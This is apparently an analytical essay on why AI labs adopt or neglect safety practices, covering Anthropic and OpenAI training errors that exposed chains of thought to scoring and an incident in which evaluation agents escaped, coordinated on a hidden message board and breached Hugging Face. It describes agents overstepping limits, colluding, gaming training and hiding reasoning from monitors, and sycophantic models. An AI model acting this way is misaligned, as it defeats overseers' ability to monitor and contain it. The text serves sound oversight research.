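Labs can easily neglect a safeguard's upkeep because the safeguard appears to be finished. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a test environment realistic enough to fool one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. Monitoring can also become less effective with newer models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Staff can undo a safeguard by mistake, as labs did when they trained models on chains of thought they had meant to leave alone.

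### Pressure and inconvenience

On 6 October 2021, a reader in the Redwood thread asked Shlegeris to imagine that it was 2035 and Redwood had built tools that made models far less dangerous with hardly any loss of performance, but the richest labs were not using them enough to avert disaster. The reader asked what had happened. Shlegeris answered with what he called a simple model, in which a lab uses a sufficiently reliable alignment technique if the pressure on it to do so is greater than the inconvenience.

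He listed five sources of pressure: the lab's leaders, its employees, investors, regulators and customers. A technique can be inconvenient for reasons other than money. It may need unfamiliar software, a more complicated process with more parts that can break, or work the lab is bad at. Shlegeris thought machine-learning researchers disliked dealing with the people they hire to label data, and so underused methods that depend on them. Some techniques depend on a lab's culture as much as its budget, because they need a capable, independent team of internal attackers whose concerns the lab takes seriously.

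Under this model, labs may leave a technique unused for three reasons. They may not care at all, though this would have surprised Shlegeris, who believed that people could persuade any existing lab to do fairly easy things. They may care somewhat but find the technique too inconvenient, which is the failure that applied research like Redwood's tries to prevent. Or the technique may make models so much worse or more expensive that labs won't use it even under strong pressure. Shlegeris guessed, without offering a calculation, that perhaps 30% of the risk of an AI accident came from cases where researchers had more or less solved the alignment problem in time but labs did not use the solution.

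To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a lab is considering two techniques, each of which would cost it $6 million a year in computing power, staff time and delay. One reduces the number of facts its chatbot makes up, and the other detects a rare kind of sabotage by its coding agents. For each technique, the table lists the groups that want it and the most the lab would spend each year to satisfy each group.

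| Source of pressure ($ million a year) | Fewer invented facts | Detecting rare sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 | 0 |
| Leaders | 2 | 2 |
| Employees | 1 | 1 |
| Investors | 1 | 1 |
| Regulators | 0 | 0 |
| Total pressure | 12 | 4 |
| Inconvenience | 6 | 6 |
| Result | The lab adopts it | The lab leaves it |

The lab may be wrong not to adopt the second technique, at least from everyone else's point of view. Suppose sabotage has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage, and the technique halves this chance. It then prevents an average of $10 million of damage a year, well above its cost. But if the lab would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the technique is worth $1 million a year to the lab's investors.

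An outside group could change the result by building a version that is easy to install, which would cut the inconvenience from 6 to 3, below the existing pressure of 4. Or a regulator could threaten a penalty that adds 5, raising the pressure to 9. If a new chief executive then has no interest in sabotage, the pressure falls by 2. The lab with the easier version drops it, because the pressure of 2 is less than the inconvenience of 3, while the regulated lab keeps the technique, because 7 is still more than 6. Making techniques easier to use therefore helps with adoption but may not be enough for the first test of a durable culture, that it survives departures.

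Job candidates can put pressure on the labs they turn down. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says that when recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says that after a few candidates do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some candidates name whatever they think will help them fit in at Anthropic.

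Shlegeris's model is useful for sorting cases, but nobody can measure pressure separately from its results. If a lab adopts an expensive safeguard, a defender can always say the pressure must have been high. The model also treats a lab as a single decision-maker weighing options, so it fits poorly when everyone wants a safeguard but no one has the job of turning it on.

### Methods that labs adopted

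Learning from human feedback is the clearest success. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, partly motivated by long-term safety, showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was closer to the desired behaviour. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons. OpenAI later applied the idea to language models to produce InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying developers in January 2022 and followed with ChatGPT that November.

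The labs developed the method themselves, and it served commercial ends as soon as it reached customers, because a model that follows instructions is easier to sell. In 2021, Shlegeris predicted that most further research of this kind would come from people who needed it for practical purposes. One drawback of adopting the method for commercial reasons is that a model trained on what people prefer can learn to flatter them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) says alignment research has overlooked this side effect.

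Written principles also came from inside the labs. In December 2022, Anthropic described a method it called constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, and a model then judges which of two answers follows them better. These judgements replace many human judgements about harmful material, which removed one of the inconveniences on Shlegeris's list, the need to work with human labellers. By May 2023, Anthropic had published the principles it used for its commercial model, Claude. OpenAI published its own, the Model Spec, a year later, and now tests whether models violate it and tracks the results across generations. Businesses that build on a model also have reason to welcome written principles, because they want the model to behave predictably.

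Safety classifiers are programs that check requests or answers for signs of danger. Anthropic relied on them in June 2026 to release Claude Fable 5, the first widely available model in its powerful Mythos class. When a classifier detects a risky request in a field such as biology or cybersecurity, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic estimates that this happens in less than 5% of sessions, including some where the request is harmless, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*.

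This inconveniences customers, but the classifiers also made the product possible. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had at first considered models of this class too dangerous to release. Anthropic uses similar tools to protect its business. *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* (iTnews) reports that one Fable 5 classifier looks for large-scale attempts to copy the model's abilities into competing models. A separate mechanism secretly makes Fable 5 less useful to anyone it detects building a rival frontier system.

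Some safety methods are easy for a lab to adopt, including a newer misuse check at Anthropic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude, after each answer, to judge whether the conversation looks harmful. Because the model has already processed the conversation, the check needs only a short instruction and a few words of output. This makes it inexpensive to run, though it does little to make the product more attractive. With Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms, so the system also ranks cases for human review. Anthropic has used it since June 2026 and says it found large-scale misuse that other methods had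 missed. Zhang and colleagues credit several earlier projects, including a blog post from Redwood, so part of the idea came from outside the lab.

Outsiders played a larger part in evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The non-profit now called METR tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and such tests have since become standard at the major labs. They reassure customers and governments, and they cost little compared with postponing a launch. Acting on a bad result is much more expensive, and a lab can adopt the tests without promising to act on what they find.

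OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in 2026 illustrates the difference. The UK's AI Security Institute found it the most capable model yet on individual cyber tasks. Within six hours, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test the final version, and OpenAI alone decided whether to release it.

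Interpretability took the longest to become useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to put the model's internal activity into words and a second copy to reconstruct that activity from the words alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity, but this doesn't guarantee that it is a faithful account. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model apparently represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

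On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The company already runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text, although the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. This work came from inside the lab and is mainly about safety. Shlegeris's model explains the timing fairly well. Text is much easier for colleagues to use than tables of numbers, and pressure had grown because models were misbehaving in real systems while their written reasoning was becoming less informative.

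The team has reduced its older, long-term effort to fully understand how models work. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers made a similar choice a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and his co-authors, explains why they turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could help solve directly. Both decisions are defensible given the failed trials of 2024–25, but they leave fewer people at these two labs seeking the deeper understanding that safety may eventually require.

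### What the labs publish and neglect

Strauss and colleagues looked for neglected subjects in 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. With help from an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 papers, about an eighth, as research on safety or reliability. The companies contributed to 383 of these and the universities to 795. Corporate work increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release. Only 4% of the corporate papers, and 6% of the academic ones, dealt with risks that arise when people use the models, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial advice, or copyright.

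Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives. A company gets a better product by studying how to make its chatbot follow instructions, but studying how the chatbot misleads patients may produce evidence for a lawsuit. This explanation is plausible, but the papers can't show why a company didn't study a subject. Academics also wrote little about these risks, perhaps because only the companies have records of how people use their models.

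Such gaps can change quickly. In an earlier study, from 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reviewed the technical safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It found none on AI control (methods that prevent a model from doing harm even if it is trying to) and saw little incentive for companies to pursue the subject. Two years later, both OpenAI and Anthropic were using monitoring of this kind. The review was also incomplete, as one reader calculated that its data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work, because the researchers had searched for particular words in titles and for papers that the companies linked on their websites.

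Finke's January 2026 count covered 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, which he had an AI model sort by title. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic, which surprised him given Anthropic's reputation. He warned that a blog post and a research paper are not equivalent, and that Anthropic's product teams might have started to publish more. Commenters on the version he posted to a discussion forum pointed out a more serious fault, which he acknowledged, that his program had missed the separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. Another commenter noted that labs publish very little of their work on making frontier models more capable, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the total effort goes to safety.

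The main problem with counting papers is that it measures what researchers produce rather than what labs use, and better counting would not fix that. Anthropic's self-assessment system appears in such a count as one blog post, though it has been checking conversations since June. A dozen papers on a method that no engineer installs would count twelve times as much. A lab could also publish less as its culture improved, if its researchers spent their time helping product teams apply old findings. To measure use, an outsider would need to know which safeguards run on which models, how often staff turn them off, and what happened to the methods the lab rejected. Labs describe their successes fairly often but rarely publish a list of rejected methods.

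### Known methods that nobody applied

The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* says in its summary that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to adopt them and are held accountable if they don't. More than 100 people contributed to it, including some from frontier labs. "Many" is imprecise, but the document gives one fairly clear example. It says the science for stopping people from using AI to make sexual images of children is comparatively mature, but common standards, wider adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove are missing.

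The contributors met in May 2026, and that summer's escapes fit their argument well. A contractor's misconfigured test environment gave Claude models internet access, and they broke into real computer systems. Engineers have known for decades how to isolate a computer from a network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the company disclosed these incidents, called them a failure of operational security and described improvements to containment and monitoring. It also reported that the models had reasoned their way towards convenient conclusions and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Known methods could have contained the models but would not have removed these tendencies, which have no such ready remedy.

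The speed of the improvements is encouraging, but isolating a test machine was probably no easier in August than in June. The pressure to do it had grown, much as pressure on the US Navy did after the submarine Thresher sank.

### Safety measures that cost money

Most of these cases fit a pattern of selective adoption, in which labs readily took up methods that improved the product, helped them release it or cost very little. This pattern would be less worrying if labs also accepted large commercial losses for safety, and there are some credible examples of them doing so.

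The strongest example is Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models. In October 2026, Amodei wrote in reply to criticism from Nathan Calvin that the company had such models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it offered them only to selected partners, who used them to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. The company had also announced its condition for release in advance, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). While Anthropic was still holding back, OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5, a model with similar abilities in cyberattacks, so an earlier launch was a real option for Anthropic.

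In the same reply, Amodei described a smaller but continuing loss. Anthropic's biology classifiers are so strict that biologists joke about them, and competitors sometimes win customers by advertising more permissive models. The company has spent months trying to reduce the false alarms but refuses to accept more missed threats in exchange. The simple version of the model would not predict that a lab would give up business to reduce a rare risk. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices Amodei listed were costly, but believes other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see.

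Anthropic's most recent sacrifice is harder to judge. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others. Before using important new training techniques, it was also checking whether they would make models harder to monitor. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which matters because most of the older industries acted only after people had died.

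techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when the training begins. It also points out that the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, and that its new products came out in September and November as usual. The newsletter does accept that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Some of the extra security also protects Anthropic's trade secrets, and smaller experiments continued during the delay, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) says will recover part of the lost time. The real cost is probably smaller than six weeks of progress, though it is unlikely to be zero.

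These losses show that a lab can put safety ahead of revenue for a time. They are weaker evidence of a durable culture, because in each case Anthropic's leaders set the condition and decided when the company had met it. Leaders with other priorities could relax the biology classifiers or start the next training run on schedule. Amodei seems to recognise this limit. In the essay announcing the delay, as Mowshowitz quotes it, he wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

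## An accepted rule that labs broke by accident

A lab can agree with safety research, announce that it follows the advice, and then fail to follow it. The best-documented case concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Researchers at the leading labs advise developers not to reward or punish a model for what it writes there. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both trained models in ways that did, mostly without knowing it.

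### Why labs try to leave the reasoning alone

Labs train models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes the behavior that earned a high score more likely. Engineers call each attempt an episode and call the task, with its tools and scoring code, an environment.

Suppose a model must fix software so that it passes a test. The model writes in its chain of thought that the fix is difficult and that it will rewrite the test instead, and then it does so. A monitor that reads the reasoning can catch this even if the finished work looks fine. If the scoring code is also given the reasoning and lowers the score because of it, the model can score better next time either by fixing the software or by rewriting the test without mentioning it. Training can reinforce either habit, and a lab that later finds only innocent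 reasoning cannot tell which one the model learned.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) set out this concern in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose roughly 40 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They considered monitoring imperfect, since a model can leave things out of its reasoning, but valuable and easy to lose. They asked developers to consider how training decisions affect monitoring, rather than proposing a ban. Anthropic's own practice soon became stricter.

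### Anthropic's errors

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before the paper came out. In an October report on whether its models might sabotage important work, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that training had put some pressure on Opus 4's reasoning and had probably discouraged it from revealing harmful information. The company had no strict policy against this. It also admitted to internal miscommunications, which became clear only when METR, the non-profit that had tested GPT-4, asked questions.

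According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that the model had received no negative reward for reasoning about deception or other misbehaviour. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low, but the people assessing the model learned how their colleagues had trained it only after an outsider asked.

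By then Anthropic had moved away from such pressure in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so that it could rely somewhat more on models' reasoning in later assessments. In December, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it was continuing its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, disclosed that a technical error had let the scoring take the model's reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01% of reinforcement learning episodes, although the company had tried to avoid any direct influence on that reasoning. In all of these episodes a simulated user asked for a long report on a subject related to misuse, and a disproportionate number came late in training. That same month, Anthropic wrote in its sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 that it did not train models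 in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way. That was the company's intention, but because of the error its training code did not always follow it.

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed a much larger error. Scoring code had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the model's reinforcement-learning episodes. The faulty environments covered computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic gave no separate percentages for them. So Anthropic had not yet noticed this error in Opus 4.6 when it reported the tiny one in the same model.

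Anthropic made this mistake even though it knew the principle. In the same document, it described how it keeps its monitors and alignment audits out of training, much as a teacher keeps exam questions from the class. It had also tested a key part of its training monitor on realistic examples of cheating, about 90% of which were caught. Anthropic concluded that the errors it found while developing Mythos Preview reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

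The same problem affected two more models. A commenter on a forum copy of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a critical post about the incidents, pointed out that it had affected 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic reported in the May system card for Opus 4.8 that technical errors had again exposed the reasoning, in about 0.1% of episodes. That is a large improvement, but the company had still not kept the rule completely.

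### OpenAI's disclosure

OpenAI at first seemed to have avoided the problem. In April 2026, Alex Mallen and his Redwood Research colleague Ryan Greenblatt applauded the company for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the scoring, in their post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. They said they had heard that people at OpenAI had put a lot of effort into this.

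In May, OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders, the models that score attempts during training, had seen chains of thought too. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI found this out by building a system to detect such grading automatically and using it to search earlier training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the affected models, the faulty grader had scored 1.5% of episodes.

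OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done substantial damage. Access to the reasoning had made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores. The company's measure of how well a monitor can read a model's reasoning also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the measure was unaffected, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately put pressure on models' reasoning, usually in more episodes than the accident had affected, and the properties it examined changed little.

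Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt was about rare statements. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote about wanting power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader penalized only those. That would be 1.5% × 0.1% of all episodes, or 15 in a million (the review gives a figure ten times higher because of an arithmetic error). OpenAI's tests could easily miss an effect this small. But training runs are so large that the model might still learn to stop mentioning such wishes, and researchers would lose evidence that something was wrong with it.

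The reviewer put the chance that the accident had suppressed concerning statements of this kind at perhaps 3%. OpenAI's staff also thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons. They added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing. The reviewer still thought the case would not convince anyone who assumes that a company reports only the evidence in its favour.

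### How much harm Anthropic's errors did

Anthropic does not know whether its 8% error changed how Mythos Preview reasons. One forum reader argued that it probably had no effect, because a program that checks whether a spreadsheet is correct would not evaluate the model's reasoning. Others replied that the scorer might well have been a model with broader instructions, which would penalise a stated intention to cheat. Anthropic's account supports them. Anthropic says the scoring code sometimes included preference models, which are trained to judge which answers are better, and that this would have put some pressure on the reasoning.

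The later test results are partly reassuring. Anthropic gave several models a harmful side task and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning. Mythos Preview mentioned the side task in its reasoning in only about 21% of attempts, compared with 77% for Opus 4.7, 93% for Opus 4.8 and 99% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had almost the same share of faulty episodes, so their rates should be much closer if exposure to the scorer was the main cause of these omissions. However, the models differ in other ways, including ability, so the comparison does not completely rule out the error as a cause.

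Greenblatt guesses that Claude models do reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's models, but mostly for other reasons. Claude sometimes does its thinking in the answer itself, which training is supposed to score. Newer models also learn from transcripts of older ones and may copy their habits. In its review of OpenAI, Redwood similarly argues that labs should not focus too much on this one error, because preventing it might not be enough to keep reasoning readable.

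### What the repetition suggests

Mallen's main criticism is that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding one technical error that exposed the reasoning, so that at least this mistake could not happen again. Labs plan to use safety tests to decide whether much more dangerous models are fit to use, and those decisions will be unreliable if staff cannot be sure that training went as intended. He expects such mistakes to become more likely as labs hand development over to AI systems, which may miss problems that nobody has asked them to look for.

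He estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training should have taken a couple of person-weeks. He is an outsider, but even ten times as much work would have been tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. In Buck Shlegeris's terms, the inconvenience was low and at least some of the pressure was present, since the company had adopted the rule voluntarily. The rule failed at a later step between research and routine practice, when someone had to make it a default and keep it working.

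Mallen also suggests, in what he labels wild speculation, that many groups were probably building environments in parallel, that any of them could expose the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. A forum reader similarly guessed that the safety staff and the engineers who run the software systems were not talking to each other. Neither had inside knowledge. If they are right, Anthropic had plenty of people who understood the danger but failed the fourth test of a durable culture, which is that it catches problems nobody was assigned to look for.

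Anthropic deserves some credit, because most of what outsiders know about its errors comes from its own documents, and a more secretive company would have looked better. It also didn't rely heavily on this safeguard. It warned in its risk reports on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview that reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful intentions. Mallen accepts that preserving readable reasoning was therefore not a top priority, and he does not take the incidents as representative of Anthropic's safety work in general. He thinks the company tries harder with the measures that matter most to its safety case.

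This defence is good but incomplete. Anthropic's internal monitoring does read the chain of thought, and the company had stopped putting pressure on that reasoning so that it could rely on it more later. The errors made this safeguard less trustworthy while Anthropic was trying to make it more useful.

### What a spot check would have found

Mallen suggests that someone could have read 100 random samples of exactly what the scoring code received. If a share *p* of episodes is faulty and the samples are independent, the chance that *n* samples include at least one faulty episode is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 100 samples, that chance is about 99.98% for the 8% error and about 1% for an error affecting 0.01% of episodes.

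The table applies the formula to four of the incidents. OpenAI did not make clear whether its 1.5% refers to all of the model's reinforcement learning, but the table assumes that it does.

| Incident | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
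| Opus 4.6, smaller error | 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

The formula assumes that the person reading the samples recognises the fault. If she overlooks half the faulty ones, the 8% error is effectively a 4% error, and she still has about a 98% chance of catching it in 100 samples. If nobody has told her that scoring code must not have access to the reasoning, she will approve every sample, however many she reads. Mallen states this condition himself, and suspects that miscommunication may have continued after Opus 4.

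The samples must also come from all parts of training. The larger error at Anthropic was confined to three areas, so if each team had checked only its own environments, most teams would have found nothing wrong. A check early in training would probably have missed the smaller Opus 4.6 error, because most of it came late. A lab that hasn't yet trained a model on a new set of environments may be unable to draw a representative sample.

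A routine spot check is therefore enough to catch errors that affect several per cent of training, provided someone is assigned to do it and knows what to look for. For rarer errors, a lab needs software that checks every environment or makes the mistake impossible. Mallen proposes changing only the chain of thought in a recorded episode and checking whether the score changes. A lab could run this test automatically and refuse to train on any environment that fails. Better still, shared software could delete the reasoning before passing an episode to any scoring code, so that an engineer building a new environment could not expose the reasoning to that code by accident. This design would keep working after its author left the company, as long as someone maintained it and no team could bypass it to meet a deadline.

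## How warnings reach the people who can stop the work

Software can prevent a mistake engineers already know about, such as letting scoring code read a model's reasoning. When the danger is new, a lab depends on someone noticing something odd and on how colleagues respond. In 2026, OpenAI staff saw an agent reaching the internet without permission, but the work continued, and about six weeks later agents broke into Hugging Face.

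### The path of a warning

A warning must get through six steps before it protects anyone:

1. Someone notices. Nobody will if the monitoring doesn't cover the test in question, or if the people on duty see so many alarms that they stop reading them.
2. That person recognises a safety matter. An engineer who finds a model using a forbidden internet connection may treat it as a network fault and close the connection, without asking why the model went looking for one.
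3. She reports it. She may not know whom to tell, may assume that someone else already has, or may fear for her job.
4. A person with stop authority hears it. The report can stay within one team, or lose its urgency as each manager summarises it for the next.
5. The work halts. The decision-maker may have a launch date to meet and demand proof of harm, as happened before the Challenger disaster, or may have no quick way to shut the system down.
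6. The lesson spreads. Often the team repairs the fault it found, and other teams and companies never hear of it.

A chain of fairly reliable steps can still be unreliable. If each of the six steps works 90% of the time and they fail independently, a warning gets through only 53% of the time (0.9^6). In a real company the failures are correlated, because a tight deadline makes people less likely to look, speak up and stop the work.

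### Three signals before the attack

About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board in July 2026, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident with two METR researchers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) is the source for most of the organisational history.

In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software. By 26 May, some had also used the service to reach the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the service as a message board, as well as instances of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI's published accounts do not identify the team or the people it told.

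Training continued, and the research model that later led the attack learned its habits while the message board and the internet connection were available. Training sometimes rewarded its agents for getting around obstacles in ways OpenAI had not intended.

On 27 June, a security tool detected something inside the research network scanning for open connections. Responders traced the scan to a run of ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. They also found the agents using the software service as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

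The agents kept the service so busy that it crashed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an account the agents had created and signs that they had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaw and told the company that makes the software. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the incident response leaders did not know about it or appreciate its significance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the rebuild erased the board.

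OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible and asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI then stopped the evaluation, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It might not have received many more alerts, because the agents had read 956 of its stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*).

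People at OpenAI noticed the problem three times. The main failure seems to have come at the next step, recognising what kind of problem it was. On 5 July, responders treated it as a software flaw and dealt with it quickly and well. They didn't treat it as evidence about the models, which had been getting around restrictions for weeks and sharing the methods. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several kinds of specialist. The company employed alignment researchers who could have seen the significance of the message board, but nobody had made sure that they, or the leaders responsible for incidents, would hear about it.

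### Which signals justified stopping

The early signals will look obvious to anyone who knows what happened later. OpenAI described them slightly differently in two documents it published on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter account for the public that they "should have".

The signal in late May is the most ambiguous. Some of the agents had been searching for files missing from their tasks, which looks more like stubbornness than an attack. But internet access from an environment meant to have none is a breach whatever the agent's reason, and the team that saw it could have recognised that at the time. It would be unfair to expect that team to halt all of OpenAI's research. A proportionate response would have been to pause the affected training runs until someone had closed the route, and to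 tell the alignment researchers. That would have been a much smaller loss than abandoning the model in July.

The alert of 27 June is hard to judge because agents taking a hacking test are supposed to do things that look like hacking, so most alarms from such a test are probably harmless. OpenAI has not said how many other alarms its on-call staff correctly dismissed that month, and without that number nobody can say how unusual this one looked. The location of the activity set it apart, because the agents were moving through OpenAI's own network. They had also found a way to communicate that nobody had given them.

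Stopping the test would also have caused little disruption, because no customer was using the system and staff could have repeated the test later. Suppose a stop costs $100,000 in staff time and delay, and an escape does $50 million of damage. Stopping is then worthwhile if there is more than a 1 in 500 chance that it prevents an escape. A lab that stopped for 200 such alerts a year would spend $20 million annually, and would break even if this prevented one escape every two and a half years. These figures are invented, but they show why "probably harmless" is a poor reason to let a test continue. An on-call engineer may still be reluctant to stop it, because a disaster is unlikely on any given night and she would have to explain a false alarm to annoyed colleagues the next morning.

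OpenAI stopped its cyber evaluations on 5 July, when the case for caution was clearest, but made the mistake of restarting them two days later. By then, it knew that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure. It had closed the route they used, but it had not established what they had been doing for the previous six weeks. OpenAI apparently considered a repaired service enough to restart. Under rules like SUBSAFE's, whoever wanted to restart would have had to show that the environment was secure.

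This assessment depends heavily on OpenAI's own account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the outside investigators spent six days at the company's offices. OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes all three early signals. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Outsiders therefore cannot tell why the on-call staff let the test continue. The staff may have judged the risk to be low, or doubted that they were allowed to stop it.

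### Warnings that executives heard

Other warnings at OpenAI reached the top of the company. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, report that two employees emailed top executives months before the July attack because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The reporters saw messages from this exchange, but the employees, who spoke anonymously, are the source for the claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards.

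If this account is right, the two employees did everything expected of them in a reporting culture. A new hotline or a faster route to management would not have helped, because management had already answered. The executives may have had other information, and a general worry about monitoring is harder to act on than a specific alert. But the worry was accurate, since OpenAI's monitors did not cover the evaluations in which the attack began.

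OpenAI had overruled a less specific warning a year earlier. In April 2025, it was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which the company published that May, the update scored well on its standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the measurements over the testers' impressions.

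The update was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, sometimes encouraging their doubts, anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April, three days after completing the release. One probable cause was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Staff had discussed sycophancy before, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured it. Even the testers, who were bothered mainly by the model's tone, had not named the problem precisely.

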